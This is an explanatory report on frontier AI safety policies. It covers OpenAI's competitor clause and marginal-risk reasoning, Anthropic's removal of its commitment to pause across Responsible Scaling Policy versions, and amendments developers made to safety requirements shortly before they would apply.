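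The requirement to stay "more protective" is weaker than it may sound because it compares OpenAI's safeguards with the other developer's, not with OpenAI's previous standard. If the rival has almost no safeguards, modest ones would be enough. If several rivals have similar models, OpenAI only has to be more protective than the one whose system triggered the clause, which may be the least careful. In the blog post, OpenAI promises to keep safeguards "at a level more protective" but doesn't say what they would be compared with.

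Even an honest developer would find it difficult to compare its protections with a competitor's, because developers keep many details of their security confidential and use different kinds of safeguards. One company might filter a model's answers while another offers the model only to vetted customers, and there is no common scale for ranking the two. OpenAI promises to share information that validates its claim, but does not specify with whom or in how much detail.

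*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post responding to the revision, says the new version has a more sensible structure but objects that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, outsiders could learn that OpenAI had loosened its requirements and still not know by how much.

The framework sets no deadline for the public notice. OpenAI has to acknowledge that it is "making the adjustment", which suggests a notice at about the time of the change. In the blog post, OpenAI writes that it "would first rigorously confirm" the change in risk, then lists the acknowledgment and other conditions. If "first" applies to the whole list, the notice has to come before the adjustment, and therefore before any release that relies on it. If it applies only to the confirmation, OpenAI could disclose the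 change in the documents it publishes with the model, when outsiders could no longer influence the decision. OpenAI also requires safeguards for Critical models during development, when there may be no release for a notice to precede.

The clause covers the level of safeguards and does not mention OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard. But a lower standard is easier to specify, so using the clause could also shorten a halt.

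OpenAI may not need the clause in many cases. Under section 4.2 of the framework, its Safety Advisory Group routinely decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, it weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of those models' safeguards. This provision closely resembles Google DeepMind's, and none of the conditions in section 4.3 apply to it.

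Section 4.3 lets OpenAI lower a requirement, while section 4.2 covers whether safeguards meet it. But the requirement is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a group that takes a rival's dangerous model as given could conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI would then have loosened its safeguards without having to make the public acknowledgment that section 4.3 requires.

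### The arithmetic of marginal risk

Small increases in marginal risk can add up. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rival's model, released without safeguards, carries a 1.00% annual risk of catastrophe. A second developer's model would add 0.01% with full safeguards and 0.10% with loosened ones.

If the second developer loosened its safeguards, the total risk would rise from 1.01% to 1.10%. That increase of 0.09 percentage points looks small beside the rival's 1.00%, and the developer might sincerely conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its model would also be ten times safer than the rival's, so its safeguards would plausibly count as more protective, even though the developer would be adding ten times as much risk as its own standard allowed.

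Now suppose that three developers are in this position, each with the same kind of model and the same clause. With full safeguards, the total is 1.03%. If all three loosen them, it is 1.30%. (Adding the risks in this way is slightly inexact, because two catastrophes could happen in the same year, but with numbers this small the difference is negligible.)

Each developer's increase is also smaller, relative to the existing total, than the one before. The first raises the total from 1.03% to 1.12%, or by 8.7%. The second raises it to 1.21%, or by 8.0%, and the third to 1.30%, or by 7.4%. A test that compares an addition with the existing total therefore becomes easier to pass as the situation gets worse. Together, the three developers raise the total by about 26%, although none of them made a decision about an increase of that size.

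In the same example, suppose the rival adds proper safeguards and its risk falls from 1.00% to 0.01%. The total would be 0.04% if the other three restored their own safeguards, and 0.31%, nearly eight times as high, if they did not. In its clause, OpenAI does not promise to restore the original safeguards once the reason for loosening them has gone.

Marginal reasoning can still be sound. How much risk a model adds depends on how many of the people who would misuse it could do the same with the rival's model. If nine out of ten could, loosened safeguards give a new dangerous ability to only one of them, and the added risk may be tiny. This reasoning depends on how far one model substitutes for another. Substitution is most plausible for misuse by people who can choose freely between equally capable models. It is much less plausible when the danger is that a model will act against its developer's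 intentions, because the harm from such an act is no smaller when a rival's model is also unsafe. OpenAI's clause covers safeguards against both kinds of danger.

### The case for competitor clauses

One argument for these clauses is that a single company can do only so much alone. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If one developer trains its model to refuse questions about weapons and another does not, people with bad intentions will use the other model. The careful developer's customers, including scientists with legitimate questions, will still face refusals.

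A developer that stops while its rivals continue may also lose influence. It can lose customers, staff and investment, and with them its ability to study the most advanced models or to affect what governments and other companies do. If the most cautious developers fall behind, less careful ones could end up leading the field.

Another argument for these clauses is that they are candid. A developer that can amend its framework at any time does not need a competitor clause to loosen its safeguards. By writing one, it tells the public in advance when it expects to loosen them, and OpenAI's version adds conditions that an ordinary amendment would not have to meet. This is only modestly better than a sudden change in the rules, because OpenAI can still amend the framework if it cannot meet the conditions.

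The problem of acting alone can also be a reason to require more of other labs, rather than letting the careful developer do less, as a competitor clause does. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by the company, OpenAI argues that a lab holding back by itself can lose ground, and therefore proposes that all labs show they have adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on capability.

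### The criticism, and how people received OpenAI's clause

The main objection to competitor clauses is that they let the least careful company affect the standards of the rest, whereas safety frameworks were supposed to encourage imitation of the most careful companies. The clauses may also reduce the pressure on the least careful company. Critics of a developer that skips safeguards can normally point to rivals that have done better, but the contrast shrinks if those rivals respond by loosening their own safeguards.

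One developer's loosening can also trigger another's, because once it has loosened its safeguards, its own model may count as one without comparable safeguards under the next company's clause. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If every company had the same clause, none could become as unprotective as the company that began the process, but the others could still end up far below what they had originally promised.

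When OpenAI published its clause, the reaction was mixed and mostly about other aspects of the updated framework. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a *Fortune* article, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the revision had split AI safety and security experts. Several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily and for making the risk categories clearer. Much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, as a risk under the framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to reduced testing of fine-tuned models but was "overall happy" to see an update.

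The two reporters described the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This description is harsher on OpenAI than the text supports. They later quoted OpenAI's statement that the rival must lack comparable safeguards, but they did not mention the conditions OpenAI would have to meet.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, made the most direct criticism, saying the line about rivals foreshadowed a race to the bottom. He took it as a signal that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. The clause supports part of this, because in it OpenAI openly named a competitor's conduct as a reason to change its safeguards. It does not establish that competition governs OpenAI's decisions in general, and the company's delays to Astra in 2026 are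 some evidence against that.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told the magazine that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable systems smarter than humans while admitting that the risks were massive. Goldman and Kahn placed his statement under their discussion of the clause, but the words they quoted do not mention it and are better read as a criticism of the race itself, of which the clause could be one symptom. Tegmark's point is still relevant to the case for competitor clauses, because the argument that lone restraint achieves little depends on there being a race, and the companies that make this argument are taking part in it.

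Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed companies' openness about how they manage risk. But she worried about shifting standards, and would find it troubling if companies gave certain risks less priority just as their models came closer to posing them. She concluded that voluntary commitments "only go so far".

### Whether a developer has used one

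No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. The most likely occasion so far was the release of Astra, but OpenAI justified it by citing stronger safeguards and did not present it as a response to a rival's actions.

OpenAI had also accepted some delay while its competitors carried on. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) on hold. This shows that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about a pause of many months, for which the argument about losing influence is strongest.

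OpenAI would have to announce any use of section 4.3, so the absence of an announcement suggests that it has not used the clause. But it would not have to announce that a rival's model had influenced an ordinary decision under section 4.2. Google DeepMind does not promise to announce such reasoning either, so it may have relied on marginal risk in a deployment decision without outsiders being able to tell. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

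OpenAI may also change its clause before ever invoking it. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which had been largely hypothetical when the company wrote them.

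## How Anthropic's commitment to pause was removed

Anthropic's promise to stop training or delay deployment when its safeguards fell behind lasted, in one form or another, from September 2023 to February 2026. The company removed it in two steps, the first of which it did not mention in its changelog. The second step, which Anthropic defended at length, started a public argument about whether the company had broken a promise. The answer depends partly on what each version of the policy committed the company to.

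### Version 1.0: a general promise

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or hold back new models if it became able to build more capable systems faster than it could meet the safety requirements of the relevant AI Safety Level (ASL). These levels were tiers of danger, each with its own safeguards. Scaling meant making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The commitment, printed in bold on the second page, covered every level, including those Anthropic had not yet defined.

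To stop in time, Anthropic said it would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning about sixfold before the danger point. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests would give a warning from 10 units onward. A model that showed no warning at 9 units would be tested again at 36, still well short of 60.

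If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyze the model. Its next step depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and update the policy before training continued.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
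- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. It made no exception for competitors' actions, apart from the clause for extreme emergencies. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when it assigned a level to its own, in order to avoid a race to the bottom. It added that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make the same risk acceptable in one of Anthropic's.

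Anthropic expected most updates to the policy to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or slightly modifying the tests or security procedures.

### Version 2.0: interim measures

Anthropic removed the sentence in bold when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. Under the new version, if a model required ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to provide the same level of assurance but could be faster or simpler to put in place. For example, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers or keep the weights on an isolated network. If such measures could not adequately reduce the risk, which Anthropic considered unlikely, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

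Anthropic kept a narrower duty to pause training. It would not train a model at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security until it had that security in place. It also reduced its promise about finances to a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

Anthropic did not mention removing the general promise in any of the changelog's eleven items. In both the changelog and *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader of either would have concluded that the commitment to pause was unchanged. The omission fits Zhu's finding that Anthropic did not clearly announce 56% of the material changes in this revision.

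The new text was stricter in at least one respect. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to delete the weights of a model that had become too capable if it could not secure them even temporarily, while version 1.0 only required senior staff to consider deletion. An interim measure also does not reduce safety if it really provides the same assurance.

But the two executives who wanted to use an interim measure would also judge whether it was good enough. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about the revision, points out that the procedure for ordinary decisions about safeguards did not extend to interim measures. Under the ordinary procedure, the executives had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They also had to share their plan for interim measures with both bodies, but the policy set no deadline.

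More importantly, the detailed rules now covered only ASL-3. Anthropic kept these rules in version 2.2, in May 2025, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. After that, the requirements to pause training and delete weights could apply only if those safeguards proved inadequate.

For more dangerous models, readers had to rely mainly on the policy's summary, where Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic repeated this description in version 2.1 (March 2025).

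### Version 3.0: delay only in some competitive situations

In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the remaining duties to pause training and delete weights, along with the description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy. It divided its safeguards into two columns, one for the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and one for industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

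The entry for models that can automate AI research shows the difference. Anthropic plans to fund unconventional security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, and systematically assess its models' behavior. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This recommendation sets a level of safety that Anthropic's planned activities may or may not reach.

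Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both described in an appendix about competitors. These commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Versions | When Anthropic must pause or delay | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | its ability to scale outstrips its ability to meet the safety procedures for a level | the required measures are in place |
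| 2.0 to 2.2 | a model in training matches or exceeds one that requires ASL-3 security, and that security is missing | ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient |
| 3.0, Anthropic in the lead | it has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
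| 3.0, careful competitors | strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | as far as it can tell, it matches or exceeds those competitors in reducing risk |

Neither duty applies if even one competitor is close behind and lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The duties also do not apply when Anthropic is unsure about other developers, because both require clear or strong evidence about them, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information. Anthropic has not stated any duty to delay a model that could help build biological weapons but is not "highly capable" in this sense. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on such models, and GovAI notes that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not do so.

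As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to commit to a high level of safeguards by default, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now commits to a lower level and promises stronger safeguards only if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

This time Anthropic published its reasoning, but readers had to look in several places to learn what had happened to the commitment. In the changelog, Anthropic called the revision a comprehensive rewrite and linked to an announcement. The announcement discussed requirements that one company could not meet alone but did not use the word "pause". The argument about pausing is in the policy's introduction, and the new rules on delay are in the appendix.

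### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. One was that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. The company had hoped that models would cross them clearly enough for it to persuade other developers and governments to act. In biology, however, it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high either. Better studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

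Another reason was that governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped to coordinate with them by the time its models needed the most demanding safeguards. It wrote that by 2026, policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress in the US federal government.

The remaining reason was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. The research organization RAND has published a scale of security levels for model weights, and it calls the top level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible." RAND expects that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

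In the policy itself, Anthropic added the argument that if one developer pauses alone, it loses ground to less careful rivals. This argument goes further than the marginal-risk reasoning behind competitor clauses, because it implies that a pause could make the world less safe, not just that it would achieve little.

If no company can reach a level of security alone, a promise to pause until it does could mean a pause of many years, so reconsidering that promise is reasonable. Ambiguous thresholds are a weaker argument for removing the duty to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous when it could not show otherwise. It could have kept that rule and paused in doubtful cases too. It chose not to because a pause would be costly and, without clear evidence of danger, might persuade nobody.

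Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, also objected to the incentives the old policy created. As GovAI summarizes his argument, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure but did not think it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. The objection is serious because a rule that distorts risk assessment can leave everyone less informed. But the incentive arises because the developer judges its own models. The judgment can be made more honest either by removing the consequence of a finding or by having someone outside the company make it.

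### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause mostly with commitments to explain itself. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones it considers significantly riskier. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk remaining after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Earlier documents from Anthropic and other companies had focused on individual models at release. A Risk Report can show that the company considers the overall danger high even if it intends to continue.

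The policy also restricts arguments from marginal risk in the reports. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and Anthropic wants to proceed partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report, as well as the two executives who normally do. The Trust therefore has a formal veto over this kind of justification, but not over amendments to the policy.

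Anthropic must seek outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. It must then give an almost complete copy to at least one outside organization with no financial interest in Anthropic, and ask that organization to publish its assessment within 30 days. Anthropic said in February 2026 that none of its current models required such a review, though it was already running trials. Two months later, in version 3.2, it also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review.

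The last addition was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It replaces the old commitment as a way to make staff across the company treat safety work as urgent. Anthropic believes the old policy did this well for ASL-3, because the company had to develop better filters for dangerous questions before it could comply. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable goals will motivate people more than standards that nobody knows how to reach. He accepts that it is an open question whether the goals will work as well without the threat of a delay.

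### What people had understood the promise to be

The dispute is about whether Anthropic led people to expect that it would keep its commitment to pause even when doing so hurt its business, not about whether it had the right to amend its policy.

Anthropic's early public statements were strong. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In October 2024 and March 2025, it also said without qualification that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, although by then a footnote elsewhere in the policy allowed it to lower its requirements because of a competitor.

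According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), individual employees went further. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. He also accused the critic of not reading the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was defending only the clarity of the conditions and never claimed they would stay the same. His words fit that explanation, but readers could easily have taken them as reassurance that Anthropic would really pause.

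Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, meaning that it would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to abandon them. Some said they were ready to pause if the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Outsiders cannot check these conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has supported the general point. He wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of version 1.0 itself, gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He said this showed poor judgment and included himself in the criticism, but he considered Hubinger's comment a bad example of the problem.

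Thomas also revealed that many staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Anthropic therefore repeated its public commitment in version 2.1 two months after staff had begun to discuss replacing it. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new policy only "very recently", so the old commitment was still official and the statement was not necessarily false. But someone deciding in March 2025 how much to rely on the commitment would have wanted to know about the discussions.

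### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it wrote the first version and speaks for himself, says the policy had always allowed this kind of revision and included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He regrets that the first version gave the impression so strongly, because he does not think unilateral commitments to pause were ever a good idea.

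Karnofsky's own record is consistent. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he suggested that voluntary commitments could contain escape clauses in case a developer that ignored such commitments was about to build more capable models. According to Mowshowitz, even Habryka acknowledges that Karnofsky described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment than other employees did.

The claim about the text is only partly right. A warning about ordinary competitors first appeared in October 2024. The closest equivalent in version 1.0 was the clause for extreme emergencies. In that version's footnote about other companies' models, Anthropic rejected the idea that a rival's risk could excuse its own. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the previous policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is how the critics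 had understood it.

Many of these critics still think Anthropic was right to drop the commitment, or at least don't want the company to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and argued that Anthropic should never have published it. He still thinks a company that makes a promise, benefits from it and then breaks it should face a penalty, even if breaking it was the best choice by then. People who defend the revision mostly discuss whether its consequences are good, so the two sides often argue about different questions.

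Mowshowitz took a similar position. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its rule, which he considered more honest than changing the rule silently just before a release. But he rejected the idea that the revision was a natural development of a living document. In his view, people had relied on the promise, and breaking it made future agreements harder among AI companies and between companies and governments. He asked Anthropic's staff to stop calling the new provisions commitments and to call them intentions.

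He overstates the change when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first unless other developers explicitly commit to hold back. Under the new appendix, Anthropic would still have to delay a highly capable model if it had a significant lead and could not argue that the risk was contained. His description is accurate if the lead is small or the model is less capable.

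There is less evidence that people relied on the promise than that Anthropic made it. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who was promised what and which decisions they based on it. Thomas thinks the policy played some role in recruiting people who worried about AI risk, but a smaller one than earlier talk that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that employees reassured him with that talk in 2022 and that the safety policy later replaced it as a reason not to worry. He saw the revision as the second time that competitive pressure had eroded such a reassurance.

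*TIME* reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." He said it made no sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". His denial is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It is easier to defend if he meant the company's broader aim of reducing risk while staying at the frontier, which the revision did not change.

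### Losses and gains

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, were mainly critical of version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought the old commitment had made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have hurt the company. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release is unlikely to alarm people as much as a pause would. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

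Chris Painter of METR warned in *TIME* that without a threshold that could halt development, danger might rise gradually and never reach a moment that sets off alarms. Under the old policy, everyone would have noticed if a model crossed a threshold and development halted. But he welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports.

Williams and Freund counted the reports' coverage of internal models among the gains, since these models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards. It had promised to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopted, if it could do so at similar or lower cost.

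Their main argument was about honesty. If Anthropic kept the commitment and paused, it would fall behind. If it kept the commitment but used the exception for competitors, it would be tempted to exaggerate how little risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly and add other measures.

This comparison is a little too favorable to version 3.0, because the temptation to exaggerate remains. Anthropic can still justify a decision by arguing that it adds little risk, though it now has to disclose more and get approval from the board and the Trust. It could have attached those conditions to the old exception and kept the commitment to pause as the default. Karnofsky considered something like this, in which the new policy would describe what Anthropic would do if it used the exception. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible sets of goals.

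Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own. For example, it could have set minimum staffing or funding for the goals in its roadmap, or required its board to approve deploying models above a certain level of capability. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, since by its own reasoning nothing else can solve it. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the commitment to pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

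### Freedom to pause without a duty

In April 2026, five weeks after releasing version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it "remain[s] free" to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even when the policy does not require a pause. Anthropic said this had already been true. The clarification corrects any impression that the company had ruled out pausing, but it creates no duty to pause, and a developer can always be more careful than its own policy requires.

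In 2023 Anthropic stated in advance the condition under which it would pause, so outsiders could in principle tell when a pause was due. Now they can tell only in the two situations described in the appendix about competitors. In any other case, Anthropic decides whether to pause, and there is no published condition that outsiders can hold it to.

Karnofsky thinks that pausing unilaterally could be right in some future circumstances. He has described these in a private document, which he may adapt for publication. He did not want Anthropic to commit to pausing in those circumstances, because he has little confidence that he could define them reliably in advance. Much would depend on the political situation and on whether the evidence of danger would persuade other people.

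He also predicted in February 2026 that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of the risk if holding back would be expensive. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

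## Amendments made when a requirement was about to apply

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule for any model. Developers have made other amendments much closer to when a requirement would take effect, sometimes within days.

A developer can have an innocent reason to amend a requirement that is about to apply, because flaws in a definition may become visible only when someone has to use it on a real model. But that is also when the developer finds out how burdensome the rule will be, and it may amend the rule to avoid that burden. The date of the amendment alone doesn't show which reason applies. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reevaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards, so some of its amendments were likely to fall close to a rule's first use.

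| Requirement | Sign that it might soon apply | Change to the text | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard | Anthropic prepares to activate it | May 14, 2025: version 2.2 excludes more insiders | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | February 10, 2026: Anthropic finds it harder to rule out | February 24: version 3.0; April 2: version 3.1; by September: version 3.4 | Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, April 2026 |
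| Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | February 2026: models pass most quick biology tests | May 26, 2026: version 3.3 | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks | August 7, 2026: OpenAI cannot rule it out for Astra | none before the release; OpenAI announces a rewrite on August 18 | Astra, September 3, 2026 |

### Relaxing a rule after missing it

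When it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its requirements. One was the round of tests that it finished three days late, after which it extended the interval from three months to six. The other three concerned the tests themselves:

- The policy named placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could work on its own. Anthropic used different tasks, although on one reading of the policy it had to amend the text first. It thought the new tasks were a better measure of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
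- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, and began to keep track of such gaps.
- In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It added a note about this to the new policy.

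Anthropic addressed one of the four shortfalls, the missing techniques, by changing its practice, and the other three by changing the text of its policy. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

The stated reason for the longer interval is plausible, since a hurried team is likely to leave out step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts. But a three-day delay is a better argument for a short grace period than for doubling the interval. Frequent tests and a wide safety margin both guard against a model passing a threshold between rounds of tests, and Anthropic made the tests less frequent while admitting that it could not measure the margin. It considered this acceptable as long as models improved smoothly with scale.

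Later rounds of testing would help show whether the explanation was right. The longer interval improved the tests if Anthropic used the extra months to apply the techniques it had been leaving out, but the amendment mainly saved work if the tests stayed the same and only became less frequent. Outsiders can at least ask which happened, because Anthropic disclosed the old rule, the shortfall and the new rule together. If Anthropic had amended the rule before the deadline, there would have been no shortfall to disclose.

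### Narrowing a security standard eight days before its first use

The ASL-3 security standard sets out which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones, meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the standard for the first time.

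Unlike the old footnote, the new one excludes a skilled engineer who steals the weights to sell them. If Anthropic's controls could not stop such an engineer, that was arguably a failure to comply under the old footnote, which could have held up further training. Under the new footnote, the standard did not cover that risk.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision. In the policy's public log, it described what had changed and referred readers to the policy's changelog for details, but gave no reason for the change. According to Zhu, this was the first revision for which Anthropic published a redline, which made the new wording easy to see.

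There is a reasonable case for the amendment. Insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop, because some employees need access to the systems that run the models. A team building the controls may discover that a standard written a year earlier promises more than any company could deliver. Anthropic had also said only that one kind of insider was *explicitly* excluded, so it may have thought that the others were implicitly excluded.

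The exclusion did not mean that Anthropic had given up on protecting against insiders. Its non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024 described an insider threat program, temporary and limited access to the weights, and a requirement that more than one person authorize such access. Anthropic could carry out these measures without claiming that they would stop a determined and skilled employee.

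Anthropic had to judge whether its controls met the standard before activating it, so an internal assessment from the spring of 2025 would be the best evidence about its motives. If the controls already met the old version, the amendment gave the company no relief and was probably a clarification. If they failed only against the insiders whom the amendment excluded, it turned a failure into a pass. That could still have been the right decision, but Anthropic should have given readers a fuller explanation than calling the change "minor".

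It would also help to know whether the exclusion was meant to be permanent. A company that had run out of time could have excluded these insiders until a stated date and kept working on the controls. A permanent exclusion makes more sense if the company believed the standard should never have covered these insiders.

### Moving a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed more often. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would reach the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems become more capable. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case". This had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the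 company had reduced them.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For that reason, it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as the announcement.

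Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. In it, Anthropic defined the threshold for automated research as the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. This is much closer to the old upper level than to the lower one. A model could do everything a junior researcher does without doubling the speed of the whole field. So whether a model had crossed this threshold no longer depended on the question that Anthropic had found hard to answer on February 10.

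Some readers then noticed that the new definition could refer either to doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall or to doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, on April 2, that it meant the first.

The second reading would have been easier for a model to satisfy. Suppose a year-long project consists of six months of researchers' work and six months of waiting for experiments. If AI doubles the researchers' speed, the project takes nine months, so progress is only a third faster although productivity has doubled. Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the substance, and the original phrase about compressing two years of progress does fit the first reading better. But the clarification removed the stricter interpretation in the same month that Anthropic gave selected organizations a much stronger model, Claude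 Mythos Preview.

Version 3.4 gives the example of a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Outsiders may find this easier to picture than a doubling of progress, because it specifies whom the model replaces and at what price. It is still a far higher threshold than automating entry-level work.

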